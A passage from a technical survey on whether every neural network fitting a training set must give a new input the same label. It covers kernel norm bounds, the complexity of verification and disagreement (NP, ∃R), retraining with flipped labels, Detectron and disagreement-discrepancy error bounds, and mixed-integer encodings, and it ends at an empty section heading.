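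The similarity needed to settle the label depends heavily on B. In the single-example case, it is √(1 − 1/B²), which is 0.6 for B = 1.25, 0.87 for B = 2 and 0.995 for B = 10. The data alone cannot supply an upper limit, because the norm of the interpolant is only a lower bound on the norm of the true function (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*). In practice, people estimate the limit with rules of thumb, which invalidates any safety guarantee based on it. Wenzel and colleagues propose estimating it from how quickly the interpolant's norm levels off as samples become denser. Their method assumes that the true function is especially smooth and can be measured without noise at chosen points.

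We can avoid choosing B by reporting the smallest norm at which disagreement is possible, √(‖s‖² + s(x)²/P(x)²). For κ = 0.8 this is about 1.67, so every fitting function with a smaller norm labels x positive. Users can then judge whether a function with a larger norm is plausible.

### Comparing the norms for the two labels

Karzand and Nowak (2019), in *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes*, use the same calculation to choose which inputs to label. They work with kernels and networks rich enough to fit any labels, where ordinary selective sampling saves no labels because every new input is undetermined. For each unlabelled input, they find the smallest norm a function can have if it fits the data and outputs 1 on that input, and the smallest if it outputs −1 instead. The smaller of these two norms is the input's score, and they request the label of the input with the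 highest score.

For kernels, Karzand and Nowak prove that the label that can be fitted with the smaller norm is always the one that s predicts. A high MaxiMin score therefore means that even the predicted label needs a large norm to fit. In the table above, the input with κ = 0 has the highest score, 1.41, and the input with κ = 0.8 has the lowest, 1.05. Whether a label is settled under a norm limit depends on the norm needed to fit the label that s does not predict, which the MaxiMin score does not measure.

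On a line, the method behaves like binary search. The smallest-norm ReLU network with one hidden layer joins neighbouring training points with straight segments, and the highest score falls midway between the closest pair of neighbours with opposite labels. If N evenly spread points form k blocks of similar length with alternating labels, the method labels all the points correctly after a number of label requests proportional to k·log N.

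However, it can be slow to reach separate groups of inputs. In a test with 13 clusters, the first 13 requests missed some of them. Karzand and Nowak also tried a second score, which measures how much the interpolant would change across all the unlabelled inputs. With that score, the first 13 requests covered every cluster.

Neither score proves that a label is settled in the full class. Both rely on the class being able to fit either label, which already makes the input undetermined, and they only rank inputs by the norm a fit needs or by how much the fit changes. For networks with many input dimensions, training may also fail to find the smallest norm, so the norms it reaches are only upper bounds on the smallest ones.

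### Freezing all layers but the last

Another way to get a definite answer is to restrict which weights can change. Suppose we fix every layer of a trained network except the last. The fixed layers turn each input z into a list of numbers φ(z), its features, and the last layer computes a·φ(z) + c. The only unknowns are a and c, so the linear-programming test for linear classifiers applies to the features.

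This is an inner restriction, so any disagreement it finds is real, because the new last layer and the frozen ones form a complete network of the original architecture. If it finds no disagreement, that result holds only for the frozen features. In the example on the line, the only feature of the network max(0, z) − 3.5 is z (for positive inputs), so the test finds 6 settled as positive. The bump, which uses three more units, labels 6 negative.

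The test is informative only when there are many more training examples than features. A hyperplane in m dimensions can split m + 1 points in general position in every possible way. So with at least as many features as training examples, the test will usually report every new input as undetermined. The CIFAR10 version of AlexNet that Zhang and colleagues used has 192 features before its last layer and 50,000 training images, so the test could return either answer.

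Other layers are harder to free because changing their weights also changes which later ReLUs are on. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by using two copies of the network, one to determine which units are on and one to compute the values. Finding a change to one layer of the second copy that meets requirements on given inputs is then a linear program. However, Fu and Li point out that the modified network is generally discontinuous. Ordinary ReLU networks are continuous, so a disagreement found this way may not come from any network in the original class.

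The choice of features can decide the result. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) trains a second classifier, called a critic, on a network's features. The critic learns to agree with the network on the original data while disagreeing as much as possible on new data, and the amount of disagreement gives an estimated upper bound on the network's error. Giving the critic only the network's final outputs produced tighter bounds that still held. Reducing the number of feature combinations also lowered the bounds, but the true error eventually exceeded them because the critic could no longer represent the ways in which the network was wrong.

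## Is it harder than verifying one trained network?

Freezing every layer but the last turns the search for a disagreeing network into a linear program. When the other layers can vary too, the difficulty is easiest to judge by comparison with verification, which researchers have studied more closely. Verification means proving that one trained network has some property on every input in a region, for example that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign changes its label. The weights are fixed, and the search runs over inputs. To decide whether every network that fits the training data gives x the same label, we instead fix x and search over weights.

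For networks with one hidden layer and two labels, both searches are in NP. For deeper networks, the search over weights may be strictly harder, because unknown weights multiply one another. But the existing proofs of extra hardness are for problems that differ from this one in important details.

### Searching over inputs

Verifying a trained network means deciding whether any allowed input produces a bad output. The network's weights are known, one list of linear inequalities describes the allowed inputs, and another describes the bad outputs. For example, the allowed inputs might be all images whose pixels are within 0.01 of a given image, and a bad output might be one where "speed limit" scores higher than "stop".

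If we knew which ReLUs are on at a bad input, we could find such an input by linear programming. With the on/off states fixed, every value in the network is a linear function of the input, and requiring each unit to match its state adds one linear inequality per unit. A list of on/off states is therefore a short certificate that a bad input exists, which puts the search for one in NP.

Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verification program Reluplex in 2017, gave a different argument that verification is in NP. They used the bad input itself as the certificate but did not show that some bad input has few enough digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange point out this gap and close it with the on/off argument. That argument bounds the number of digits because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution has one with polynomially many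 digits. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, so is the number of on/off lists to try, and verification takes polynomial time.

In general the problem is NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a compact construction that shows why. Take a graph, which is a set of points with edges between some of them, and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each point. Each edge between points i and j gets two ReLUs:

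max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The output is the sum over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, the output is a convex function of any one input, so it is largest when that input is 0 or 1. The network therefore reaches its largest output at some point where every input is 0 or 1, and the output there is the number of edges that join a 0 to a 1. Finding the largest such number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. For a triangle the largest output is 2, since any division of three points into two groups leaves at least one edge inside a group. For a large graph, proving that the output never exceeds some number can be very hard, even though the network has one hidden layer and all its weights are 1 or −1.

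Restricting the network in other ways does not make the problem much easier. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that it is NP-complete for networks only four units wide, if the number of layers can grow.

The problem also remains hard when the weights are slightly perturbed. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight of a hard network and shows that no exact method runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly. The proof uses networks whose safe and unsafe versions differ by a margin that grows in proportion to their size, so the accumulated noise almost never changes the answer.

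### Comparing two fixed networks

Suppose two training runs produce two networks that fit the same data, and we want to find an input they label differently. The weights of both are known, so this is another search over inputs. A certificate lists the on/off states of the units in both networks, and a linear program checks whether some input produces those states and gets different labels.

This search is also NP-hard. Suppose we subtract k − 0.5 from the output of the network for a graph and compare the result with a network that outputs −1 everywhere. The two networks give different labels somewhere in the box exactly when the graph has a cut of at least k edges. Finding an input where two networks disagree is therefore NP-complete, and proving that they agree throughout a region is coNP-complete, even with one hidden layer.

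The complexity can change with the definition of agreement. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether two networks' outputs always differ by less than a given amount is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that this proof does not transfer directly to class labels, because a change of label requires another output to be strictly larger. According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), checking whether two networks compute exactly the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up. With one hidden layer, each ReLU bends the function along one hyperplane, so we can subtract one network from the other and check whether the bends cancel on each hyperplane and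 whether what remains is zero.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test of exact equality for some networks with two hidden layers. The test requires that the architecture have a bottleneck and that the weights have no special coincidences. If the weights can be arbitrary, the problem becomes coNP-hard again.

None of these tests can show that an input is settled, because they compare only two of the fitting networks.

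### Searching over weights

A network with one hidden unit and one input is enough to show what changes when the weights are unknown:

f(z) = c + a·max(0, w·z + b)

In verification, a, b, c and w are known numbers and z is unknown. For the earlier example max(0, z) − 3.5, the output is z − 3.5 when the unit is on, which is linear in z. In the disagreement question z is known, say 6, and the other four are unknown. When the unit is on, the output is

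c + 6aw + ab

This contains the products aw and ab, so guessing which units are on no longer leaves a linear program.

With one hidden layer and one output, we can remove the products by rescaling each ReLU without changing the function, as in the earlier calculation of weight sizes. This time we multiply each unit's w and b by |a|, the size of its output weight, so that every output weight becomes 1 or −1 (or the unit is always off). A certificate then lists the sign of each unit's output weight and whether the unit is on or off at every training input and at x. The constraints are linear in the remaining unknowns. We can require outputs of at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones, as for linear classifiers.

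With one hidden layer and two labels, deciding whether x is undetermined is in NP, as is finding a bad input for one trained network. But a certificate of disagreement is much larger than a verification certificate. For a network with 100 hidden units, a verification certificate lists 100 on/off states. With 1,000 training examples, a certificate of disagreement lists 100 states for each of 1,001 inputs (the training examples and x), or 100,100 in total, plus 100 signs.

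Rescaling fails when the network has a second output unit, because each hidden unit then has two output weights. Making one of them 1 or −1 leaves the other as an unknown that multiplies an unknown activation. A second hidden layer causes the same problem, since each unit in the first layer usually feeds several units in the second. In the deeper networks that Brand and colleagues can train in polynomial time, each hidden unit feeds at most one other, so rescaling still removes the products.

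### Training with exact targets

If the products remain, fitting a network can be as hard as solving polynomial equations. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs, where the outputs must match given numbers exactly. The proof starts from systems of equations of the forms x + y = z and x·y = 1, which can encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Some of the network's weights represent the unknowns.

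The result holds even when every unit is an identity unit, which passes its sum along unchanged. But this depends on Abrahamsen and colleagues' choice of which connections to leave out, because identity networks with all the connections between neighbouring layers would be easy to train. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) removed this weakness using networks with every connection, one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs, and training examples with only 13 different targets. They note that with one output instead of two, the problem is in NP, as the rescaling argument implies.

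Some of these training sets contain only rational numbers, yet every network that fits them has an irrational weight. Bertschinger and colleagues show that one can force √2 in this way, or any other root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The weights of such a network can't all be written exactly as fractions or finite decimals, so the simplest kind of certificate is unavailable.

Nobody knows how much harder ∃R is than NP, if at all. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, report that ∃R lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and that nobody has ruled out that it equals NP. Abrahamsen and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with the question of whether eleven squares of side 1 fit into a larger square of a given size. We can write this question as a modest system of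 polynomial inequalities, but mathematicians know only that the smallest possible side is between about 3.788 and 3.878.

Both training theorems require an exact fit and a number of hidden units that grows with the data. Abrahamsen and colleagues do not know whether getting within a small error of the best fit is equally hard. They regard their theorem as an indication of practical difficulty rather than "an ultimate truth".

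For exact targets, asking whether some fitting network outputs a particular number v at x is the same as training with (x, v) as one more example, so it is also ∃R-complete. The difficulty of deciding whether two fitting networks give different outputs at x is less clear. The earlier reduction from fitting to disagreement relied on having only two labels, so that an undetermined input could take either one. With numerical outputs, an undetermined input may still be unable to take the value that the next training example requires.

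### Class labels in place of exact targets

A classifier only has to get the label right, and many different outputs usually give the same label. The theorem of Bertschinger and colleagues does not cover this case. They show that if the training set contains only two different target vectors, the problem is in NP, because the two vectors lie on a line and a single output can represent the position along it. Hardness therefore requires at least three targets that do not lie on one line. For three or more classes, a common choice is one-hot targets, which have a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest investigating targets with this kind of structure but do not determine the complexity of the problem for them.

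Even one-hot targets are stricter than necessary, since a classifier only needs its largest output to be in the right position. If a network labels all the training examples and x as required, with no ties, then a small enough change to its weights doesn't change any of those labels, so we can round the weights to rational numbers. Class labels can therefore never force a network to have an irrational weight, and a proof that works by forcing exact equations does not work for class labels.

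Rounding is not enough to put the problem in NP, because the rounded weights may still need too many digits. One example is the set of conditions z₁ > 2, z₂ > z₁², z₃ > z₂² and so on. Any solution remains valid after small changes, but with 30 unknowns the last one is greater than 2 to the power 2²⁹, a number with more than 160 million decimal digits. A deep network also multiplies weights across its layers, and the results above do not rule out training labels that force similarly long weights.

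For deeper networks, or for three or more classes, deciding whether x is undetermined is in ∃R, but these results show neither that it is in NP nor that it is ∃R-hard. In these cases it is still a conjecture that deciding disagreement is harder than verifying one trained network, supported mainly by the results for exact targets.

### Weights confined to narrow intervals

A more recent theorem is closer to the disagreement question because it concerns a search over weights with the input fixed. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies faults in the memory or hardware that holds a network's weights. Each weight may lie anywhere in its own interval around its intended value, and the problem is to decide whether some combination of weights leads to a dangerous output. Wurm proves that this problem is ∃R-complete even with one fixed input and only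 identity units. If the weights are known, a network of identity units is a linear function, and every standard verification problem about it can be solved in polynomial time.

The construction is short enough to follow on an example. Suppose two unknowns must satisfy p·s = 1 and p + p = s. The only positive solution is p = 1/√2, about 0.7071, and s = √2, about 1.4142. Wurm's method turns these equations into a network whose single input is fixed at 1:

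- One edge from the input has weight p, so the unit at its end has the value p. Another edge gives a unit with the value s in the same way.
- A third weight, q, is on two edges. The edge from the input gives a unit with the value q, and the edge from the unit with value p gives a unit with the value q·p.
- The outputs must satisfy three linear equations: q = s, q·p = 1 and p + p = s, where q·p is the value of a single unit.

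The first equation makes q a copy of s, so the second becomes p·s = 1. If p must lie between 0.707 and 0.708, and s and q between 1.414 and 1.415, there is exactly one solution, and it is irrational. Solving larger systems of the same two kinds of equation is ∃R-complete, even when each variable is known in advance to lie in a very short interval.

Narrow tolerances do not make the problem easier. For a network with P weights, the problem stays ∃R-complete even if the intervals shrink as fast as 1/P² (one-millionth for 1,000 weights) or any other fixed power of 1/P.

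Wurm's problem differs from the disagreement question in three ways that matter to the proof. The intervals replace training data, so the network does not have to fit any examples. The outputs must satisfy equations, whereas a disagreeing network only has to give x the other label. Some weights appear on two edges, which an ordinary fully connected network does not allow.

Wurm partly addresses the difference between equations and labels. For ReLU networks, he makes the output the sum of the absolute errors in all the equations. Deciding whether this output is strictly positive for every choice of weights in the intervals is complete for ∀R, the class of complements of problems in ∃R. This resembles asking whether every network in a class labels x positive, except that the output here is never negative and can fail to be positive only by being exactly zero. The hardness proof therefore applies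 only if an output of zero counts as disagreement.

Shared weights are common in practice, since a convolutional network uses each filter weight at many places in the image. Wurm leaves open the complexity of the interval problem for networks in which each weight is on only one edge. If the specification can also include linear equations between weights, the problem is hard again, because an equation can force two separate weights to be equal.

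The problem is easier when no weights are shared, all units are identity units, and the only condition is that the output be below zero. Because each weight is on only one edge, the output is a linear function of any single weight when the others are held fixed. The output therefore reaches its lowest value with every weight at one end of its interval. A list of those ends is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP. With several equations at once, or with ReLUs, the solution may lie inside the intervals, and this argument can fail.

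Wurm's paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026. He states that a language model helped draft arguments and that he checked every proof. Readers can check the core of this proof by hand, as in the example, but it relies on an earlier theorem about equations whose unknowns lie in short intervals.

### Weights with a limited number of digits

The ∃R results all allow weights to be arbitrary real numbers, which no computer can store. Doron-Arad and Mossel require the weights to be fractions whose total bit length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the problem. A network can then be checked in polynomial time by running it on the training examples and comparing the outputs. Training deep ReLU networks is therefore in NP under their definition, and it is NP-complete.

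The argument also requires the network to run in polynomial time, which depends on the activation function. A ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by weights of limited length, so each layer adds only a limited number of digits. If the units square their inputs, the number of digits can double at each layer, and the numbers soon become too long to write down. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that training deep networks with squaring or other non-linear polynomial units is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers believe that such problems lie outside NP.

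The same reasoning applies to disagreement. If we consider only ReLU networks whose weights have limited bit length, a disagreeing network is a short certificate that x is undetermined, however many layers or output classes there are. Deciding whether x is undetermined is then in NP, as is finding a bad input for one trained network. Limiting the weights this way removes any extra difficulty from real-valued weights.

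Networks whose weights have a limited number of digits are a subset of the networks with real weights, so agreement among them does not prove that networks with longer weights agree. For most purposes this restriction matters little, because the networks that people train have weights of 8, 16 or 32 bits. A proof of agreement for all weights in one of these formats would cover every network of that architecture that a computer could store in that format.

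Such a proof would still have to account for rounding. Doron-Arad and Mossel assume exact arithmetic on the stored weights, but real hardware rounds the result of each operation, which could change a label when two outputs are nearly equal. They describe their model as closer to practice than one with real-valued weights, but still some way from it.

### From one input to a region

We can also ask whether all the fitting networks agree throughout a region, such as all images close to a given one. A counterexample is an input in the region and two fitting networks that label it differently. For real weights, deciding whether one exists is still in ∃R, because the input and the weights are all existentially quantified. For weights of limited length, it is still in NP, since the two networks and their on/off states at the input form a certificate. The question is at least as hard as the one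 about a single input, because a region can consist of one point.

The complexity can rise further if membership in the class depends on how a network behaves across a whole region. One restriction considered earlier admits only networks whose label stays constant within a fixed distance of every training input. A disagreeing network is then no longer easy to check, because confirming that it belongs to the class is itself a verification problem. The search must find weights for which the network meets the condition at every input near the training data. Wurm considers a problem of the same form, in which a faulty network is repaired by changing a few weights so that it behaves correctly on a whole region. He places the problem one level above NP if the new weights come from a finite grid, and one level above ∃R if they are real numbers. He conjectures that each version is complete for its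 level.

The table gives the complexity of finding a counterexample for ReLU networks, unless it lists another type of unit. Proving that none exists belongs to the complementary class, which is coNP where the table lists NP and ∀R where it lists ∃R.

| Question | A counterexample exists if | Known complexity of finding one | Unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one trained network behave correctly on a whole region? | there is an input | NP-complete, even with one hidden layer | – |
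| Do two fixed networks give the same labels on a whole region? | there is an input | NP-complete, even with one hidden layer | – |
| Do all fitting networks give x the same label? | there are weights | in ∃R; in NP for one hidden layer and two labels, or for weights of limited length; NP-complete for two threshold units with an AND output | whether it is in NP or ∃R-hard for real weights with more layers or more labels |
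| Do all fitting networks agree on a whole region? | there are weights and an input | in ∃R; in NP for weights of limited length; at least as hard as for one input | whether it is in NP or ∃R-hard for real weights |

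## What does retraining with the opposite label show?

The simplest way to look for a disagreeing network is to train one. Suppose a trained network labels x positive. We add x to the training set as a negative example and train the same architecture again. If the new network labels x negative and still fits every original training example, x is undetermined. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With three or more labels, we can repeat the search for each alternative.

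A large network can flip its label for almost any input while still fitting the data, since three spare units are enough. Researchers therefore usually measure how many training steps a flip takes, or how much it increases the loss or the size of the weights, rather than test whether it is possible.

### Choices in the search

Training can continue from the old weights or start from scratch. Continuing takes much less compute. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained an image classifier for 200 passes through its data, but allowed at most 10 passes for each network they trained to disagree with it.

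However, a search that starts from the old weights may get stuck near them. In the earlier example with two hidden units and nine training examples, the network we have becomes a disagreeing network if we swap its two weights on s, from −1 and 5 to 5 and −1. If both weights change at the same rate, they both equal 2 halfway through, and the network then mislabels the training input in which only s equals 1. A search that avoids worsening the fit could stop before that point. It would also fail on the version with ten training examples, where no disagreeing network exists, so its failure wouldn't tell us whether there is one.

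Training from scratch avoids this problem but brings back the biases of ordinary training. The 20 networks that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch sometimes all agreed on a wrong label, and preliminary tests with 40 networks gave much the same results. How much disagreement restarts produce also depends on the data. After training on 400 random handwritten digits, two of their networks disagreed on an average of 2.9% of test digits. On STL-10, a set of photographs, two networks trained on 2,580 images without any flipped labels disagreed on an average of 33%.

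Repeated failures to find a disagreeing network put an upper bound on the chance that another run of the same kind will succeed. If 20 independent runs all fail, we can be 95% confident that a single run succeeds less than 14% of the time. After 300 failures, the bound is 1%. But these bounds apply only to this training procedure, and a disagreeing network may have weights that the procedure never reaches.

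The weight on x in the loss also matters. If it is too small, training may not flip x, and if it is too large, the network may misclassify some original examples in order to flip x. When Ginsberg and colleagues train a network to disagree on n inputs, they give each input a weight of 1/(n + 1), so that all n flips together count for less than one correct training example. For a single input, the weight is 1/2. Rejectron, an earlier algorithm that they build on, gets a similar effect by copying the training set once for each example in it, which turns 50,000 examples into 2.5 billion.

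The argument is about the number of mistakes, but training minimises a smooth loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the required label. If the network gives x a 0.0001 probability of being negative, the loss on x is 9.2, or 4.6 after weighting. An original example that the network narrowly misclassifies has a loss of about 0.7. Training can therefore lower the total loss by flipping x even if the network then narrowly misclassifies six original examples. If a run flips x but misclassifies some training examples, a lower weight or longer training may fix this. If it fits the training examples but not x, a higher weight may help.

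A low average loss does not guarantee an exact fit. With an average of 0.001 on 50,000 examples, a network could still get 72 of them wrong, and only an average below about 0.000014 would rule out mistakes. Checking each example is simpler. A run that flips x but misses three examples has failed, though it suggests that a disagreeing network may be close by. We can then freeze every layer but the last and use linear programming to look for last-layer weights that correct the three mistakes and keep the flip.

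### Flipping one input or a whole batch

Most experiments try to flip many inputs with one network, which is harder than flipping each input separately. In the threshold example, with negatives at 0 and 2 and positives at 5 and 7, a threshold of 3.5 labels 3 negative and 4 positive. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 flips the label of 3, and raising it to 4.5 flips the label of 4. No threshold flips both, because it would have to label 3 positive and 4 negative. So if a network fails to flip some input in a batch, a separate run on that input may still succeed.

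Ginsberg and colleagues reduce this problem in Detectron, their test for whether a batch of new, unlabelled inputs differs from the training data in a way that could make a classifier unreliable. Detectron trains up to five networks in turn. Each network has to flip only the inputs that the earlier ones did not, and the test counts an input if any network flips it.

Detectron first runs this procedure on 100 random batches of ordinary inputs, which come from the same source as the training data but are new to the classifier. It then raises an alarm if the networks flip more of the new batch than they did in 95% of those runs. The tests used three kinds of new data:

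- CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for CIFAR10, on which the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%
- tissue images from a hospital outside the training set, on which accuracy fell from 93% to 81%
- heart disease records from other hospitals

The table compares Detectron with a test that trains several networks from different random starts, without flipping any labels, and counts how often they disagree. Each percentage is the share of new batches that set off the alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

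| New data | Inputs in batch | Random restarts | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 10% | 97% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 13% | 96% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 82% |

On the tissue images, disagreement among restarts rarely revealed the shift, but networks trained to disagree changed the labels of the new images much more easily than those of ordinary images. Agreement among restarts is therefore weak evidence that a disagreeing network would be hard to find. The heart disease comparison is harder to interpret because Detectron used decision trees on that data, while the restarts used small neural networks.

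These results do not prove that any particular input is undetermined, because Ginsberg and colleagues did not check that each network fitted every training example. Instead, they stopped training a network if its accuracy on held-out ordinary data fell by more than 5%.

The comparison stops working with longer training because the networks eventually flip every input in both kinds of batch, so Detectron measures how quickly training can flip inputs. In a test with batches of 100 CIFAR images, the gap between new and ordinary images was widest after about 50 training steps, but 10 steps were enough to tell the two apart almost perfectly. As a rough guide, Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the networks flip about half of the ordinary inputs.

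The images that flipped early also seem to be mostly ones that the original classifier had got wrong. As Ginsberg and colleagues added networks, the classifier became more accurate on the images that remained unflipped.

### Disagreement discrepancy

Another approach is to search a class so small that flips often fail. One example is the critic from *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, by Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg, which is linear in a frozen network's features or final outputs. For a network h and a critic h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

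Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement rate on new inputs) − (disagreement rate on original inputs)

If the critic were the true labelling, Δ would equal the rise in the network's error rate from the original data to the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labelling has no larger discrepancy than the critic they find. The network's error rate on new data is then at most its error rate on the original data plus Δ. For example, if the network is wrong on 10% of the original data and the critic disagrees with it on 30% of new inputs and 4% of original ones, the bound is 10% + (30% − 4%) = 36%.

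Another term accounts for sampling error. At 99% confidence, it adds about 3 percentage points with 10,000 inputs of each kind, but 19 points when only 68 of the inputs are new, as in some of the tests.

Across 11 image benchmarks, Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics from several starting points and kept the one with the largest discrepancy. For most training methods, critics trained on the final outputs gave bounds that held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 points on average. Critics trained on the full features gave bounds that always held but differed from the true error by 28 points on average. The best earlier prediction method gave an estimate at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases.

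The bounds held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make the features of original and new data similar. The critics again used the final outputs. A critic can agree with the network on the original data but disagree on the new data only if the features distinguish the two. This training removes some of those differences, so the critic may fail to disagree even when the network is wrong.

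A badly chosen loss can also make the critic fail. With two labels, the usual losses amount to ordinary training with the label flipped. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more labels, the losses behind Detectron and the error bounds can be lowest for the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. Suppose there are ten labels and an input is half as common in the original data as in the new data. Disagreeing on it raises Δ, so the best critic should disagree. But Detectron's loss is lowest for a critic that gives the original label a probability of 1/3 and splits the rest equally among the other nine, at about 7% each. The original label is still the most likely, so this critic agrees with the network.

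Marchant and colleagues replace this with a loss that depends only on the probability of the original label, so it doesn't matter how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other labels. Across 130 combinations of dataset and trained network, searching with this loss found the largest discrepancy almost 80% of the time. The search with Rosenfeld and Garg's older loss covered the same linear critics, so it had often missed a better one. Even with the new loss, the error bounds failed more often than they should at the strictest confidence levels.

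The new loss also improved Detectron on heart disease records with five severity levels. With batches of ten patients, the chance that a shifted batch scored higher than an ordinary one rose from 82% to 91%.

Retraining for every batch takes a lot of computation and requires access to the training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by sampling. Its method, D3M, trains the last layer to produce a range of possible scores for each input. It then draws many sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. Because the samples mostly agreed with the average, Nguyen and colleagues flattened the predicted probabilities and drew each label at random from them. A disagreement may therefore result from the random draw, and it doesn't provide a network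 that fits the data.

D3M detected fewer shifts than Detectron in six of nine comparisons on the same three kinds of data, even though it had an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a 10% false alarm rate, while their figures for Detectron match the original ones, which were obtained at a 5% rate.

### When the cost of a flip is evidence

For kernel methods, the cost in norm has an exact formula. If the interpolant outputs s(x) > 0 at x, requiring −1 there instead of 1 raises the smallest squared norm by

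4s(x) / P(x)²

where P is the power function. In the earlier example with one training input, this is 8.9 at a similarity of 0.8 and zero at a similarity of 0. For neural networks, which have no such formula, a flip that looks expensive may just be one for which training found a poor solution.

The difference in loss between the two labels is informative only if something limits how closely the network can fit the data. If the network can fit x with either label, the difference shrinks towards zero as training continues. Training for a fixed number of steps or penalizing large weights keeps the two labels distinguishable, but the size of the difference then depends on the limit chosen.

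The number of steps can also depend on features of x unrelated to the training labels. Suppose that only the last layer changes and that we ignore its constant term and the other examples. If we double all the features of x, the output that training must reverse doubles, but each step changes it by four times as much, so the flip takes about half as many steps. It therefore makes sense to compare x only with similar inputs, using the same training procedure for each. If x comes from the same source as 99 comparison inputs, the chance that it is among the five that flip in the fewest steps is 5%. A flip in very few steps compared with those inputs therefore suggests that x is unusual.

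To treat a label that is hard to flip as evidence that the label is correct, we also have to assume that the true rule is one that retraining can reach easily. Rosenfeld and Garg defend a version of this assumption. When every reasonably simple rule that roughly fits the original data implies a low error rate on new data, they consider a low error rate more likely than a very complex true rule. We also have to assume that the search finds easy flips when they exist, and Marchant and colleagues showed that it does not always do so. Even if both assumptions hold, the label may be undetermined, because the class can contain a network that disagrees but is hard to reach.

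The class of networks must also suit the problem. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in the plane whose true boundary is a quadratic curve, and two groups of new points, one near the training data and one farther away. Linear classifiers that fit the training data agree with one another on both groups, although they cannot represent the true boundary. Quadratic classifiers can disagree on the far group but not on the near one. Classifiers with cubic or more complex boundaries can disagree even on the near group.

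## How far can mixed-integer programming and exact search decide it?

When retraining fails to flip the label of x, the cause may be the training procedure. An exact solver covers the whole class, so if it finishes without finding a disagreeing network, the class contains none.

The usual tool is mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer program is a list of linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, often with a quantity to minimise or maximise. In the disagreement test, the unknowns include the network's weights. Each training example adds inequalities that require its correct label, and x adds inequalities that require the opposite of the trained network's label for x. If the solver finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities, those weights define a network that fits the data but disagrees on x. If it reports that no solution exists, every fitting network in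 the class agrees on x. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the question undecided.

### Removing the products

A network multiplies its weights by activations, the outputs of its hidden units. Both are unknown here, so their products are not linear. Threshold units offer a way out, because an activation u is then either 0 or 1, and its product with a weight a is either 0 or a. If a lies between −1 and 1, four linear inequalities force a new variable s to equal the product:

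−u ≤ s ≤ u

a − (1 − u) ≤ s ≤ a + (1 − u)

When u is 0, the first line gives s = 0. When u is 1, the second gives s = a.

Kurtz and Bah (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use this method with weights limited to the range from −1 to 1. They show that the network can still compute the same functions, because dividing a threshold unit's weights and threshold by the same positive number doesn't change when the unit is on. The weights can therefore remain real numbers.

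ReLU activations are real numbers too. With one hidden layer and one output, the rescaling described earlier turns the output weights into 1 or −1, which removes their products with the activations. In deeper ReLU networks, real weights multiply real activations, and no similar exact method is available. For real weights in general, Wurm's theorem rules out a compact encoding unless ∃R equals NP. We can still restrict each weight to a small range of whole numbers and write it in binary. Each digit is 0 or 1, so its product with a bounded activation again takes four inequalities. An eight-bit weight needs eight such products for every training example.

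Most of the experiments combine whole-number weights with two-valued activations. *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming* (Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith, 2020) lets each weight be any whole number from −P to P and uses activations of −1 or 1. The number of variables in its program doesn't depend on P.

### One hidden layer in full

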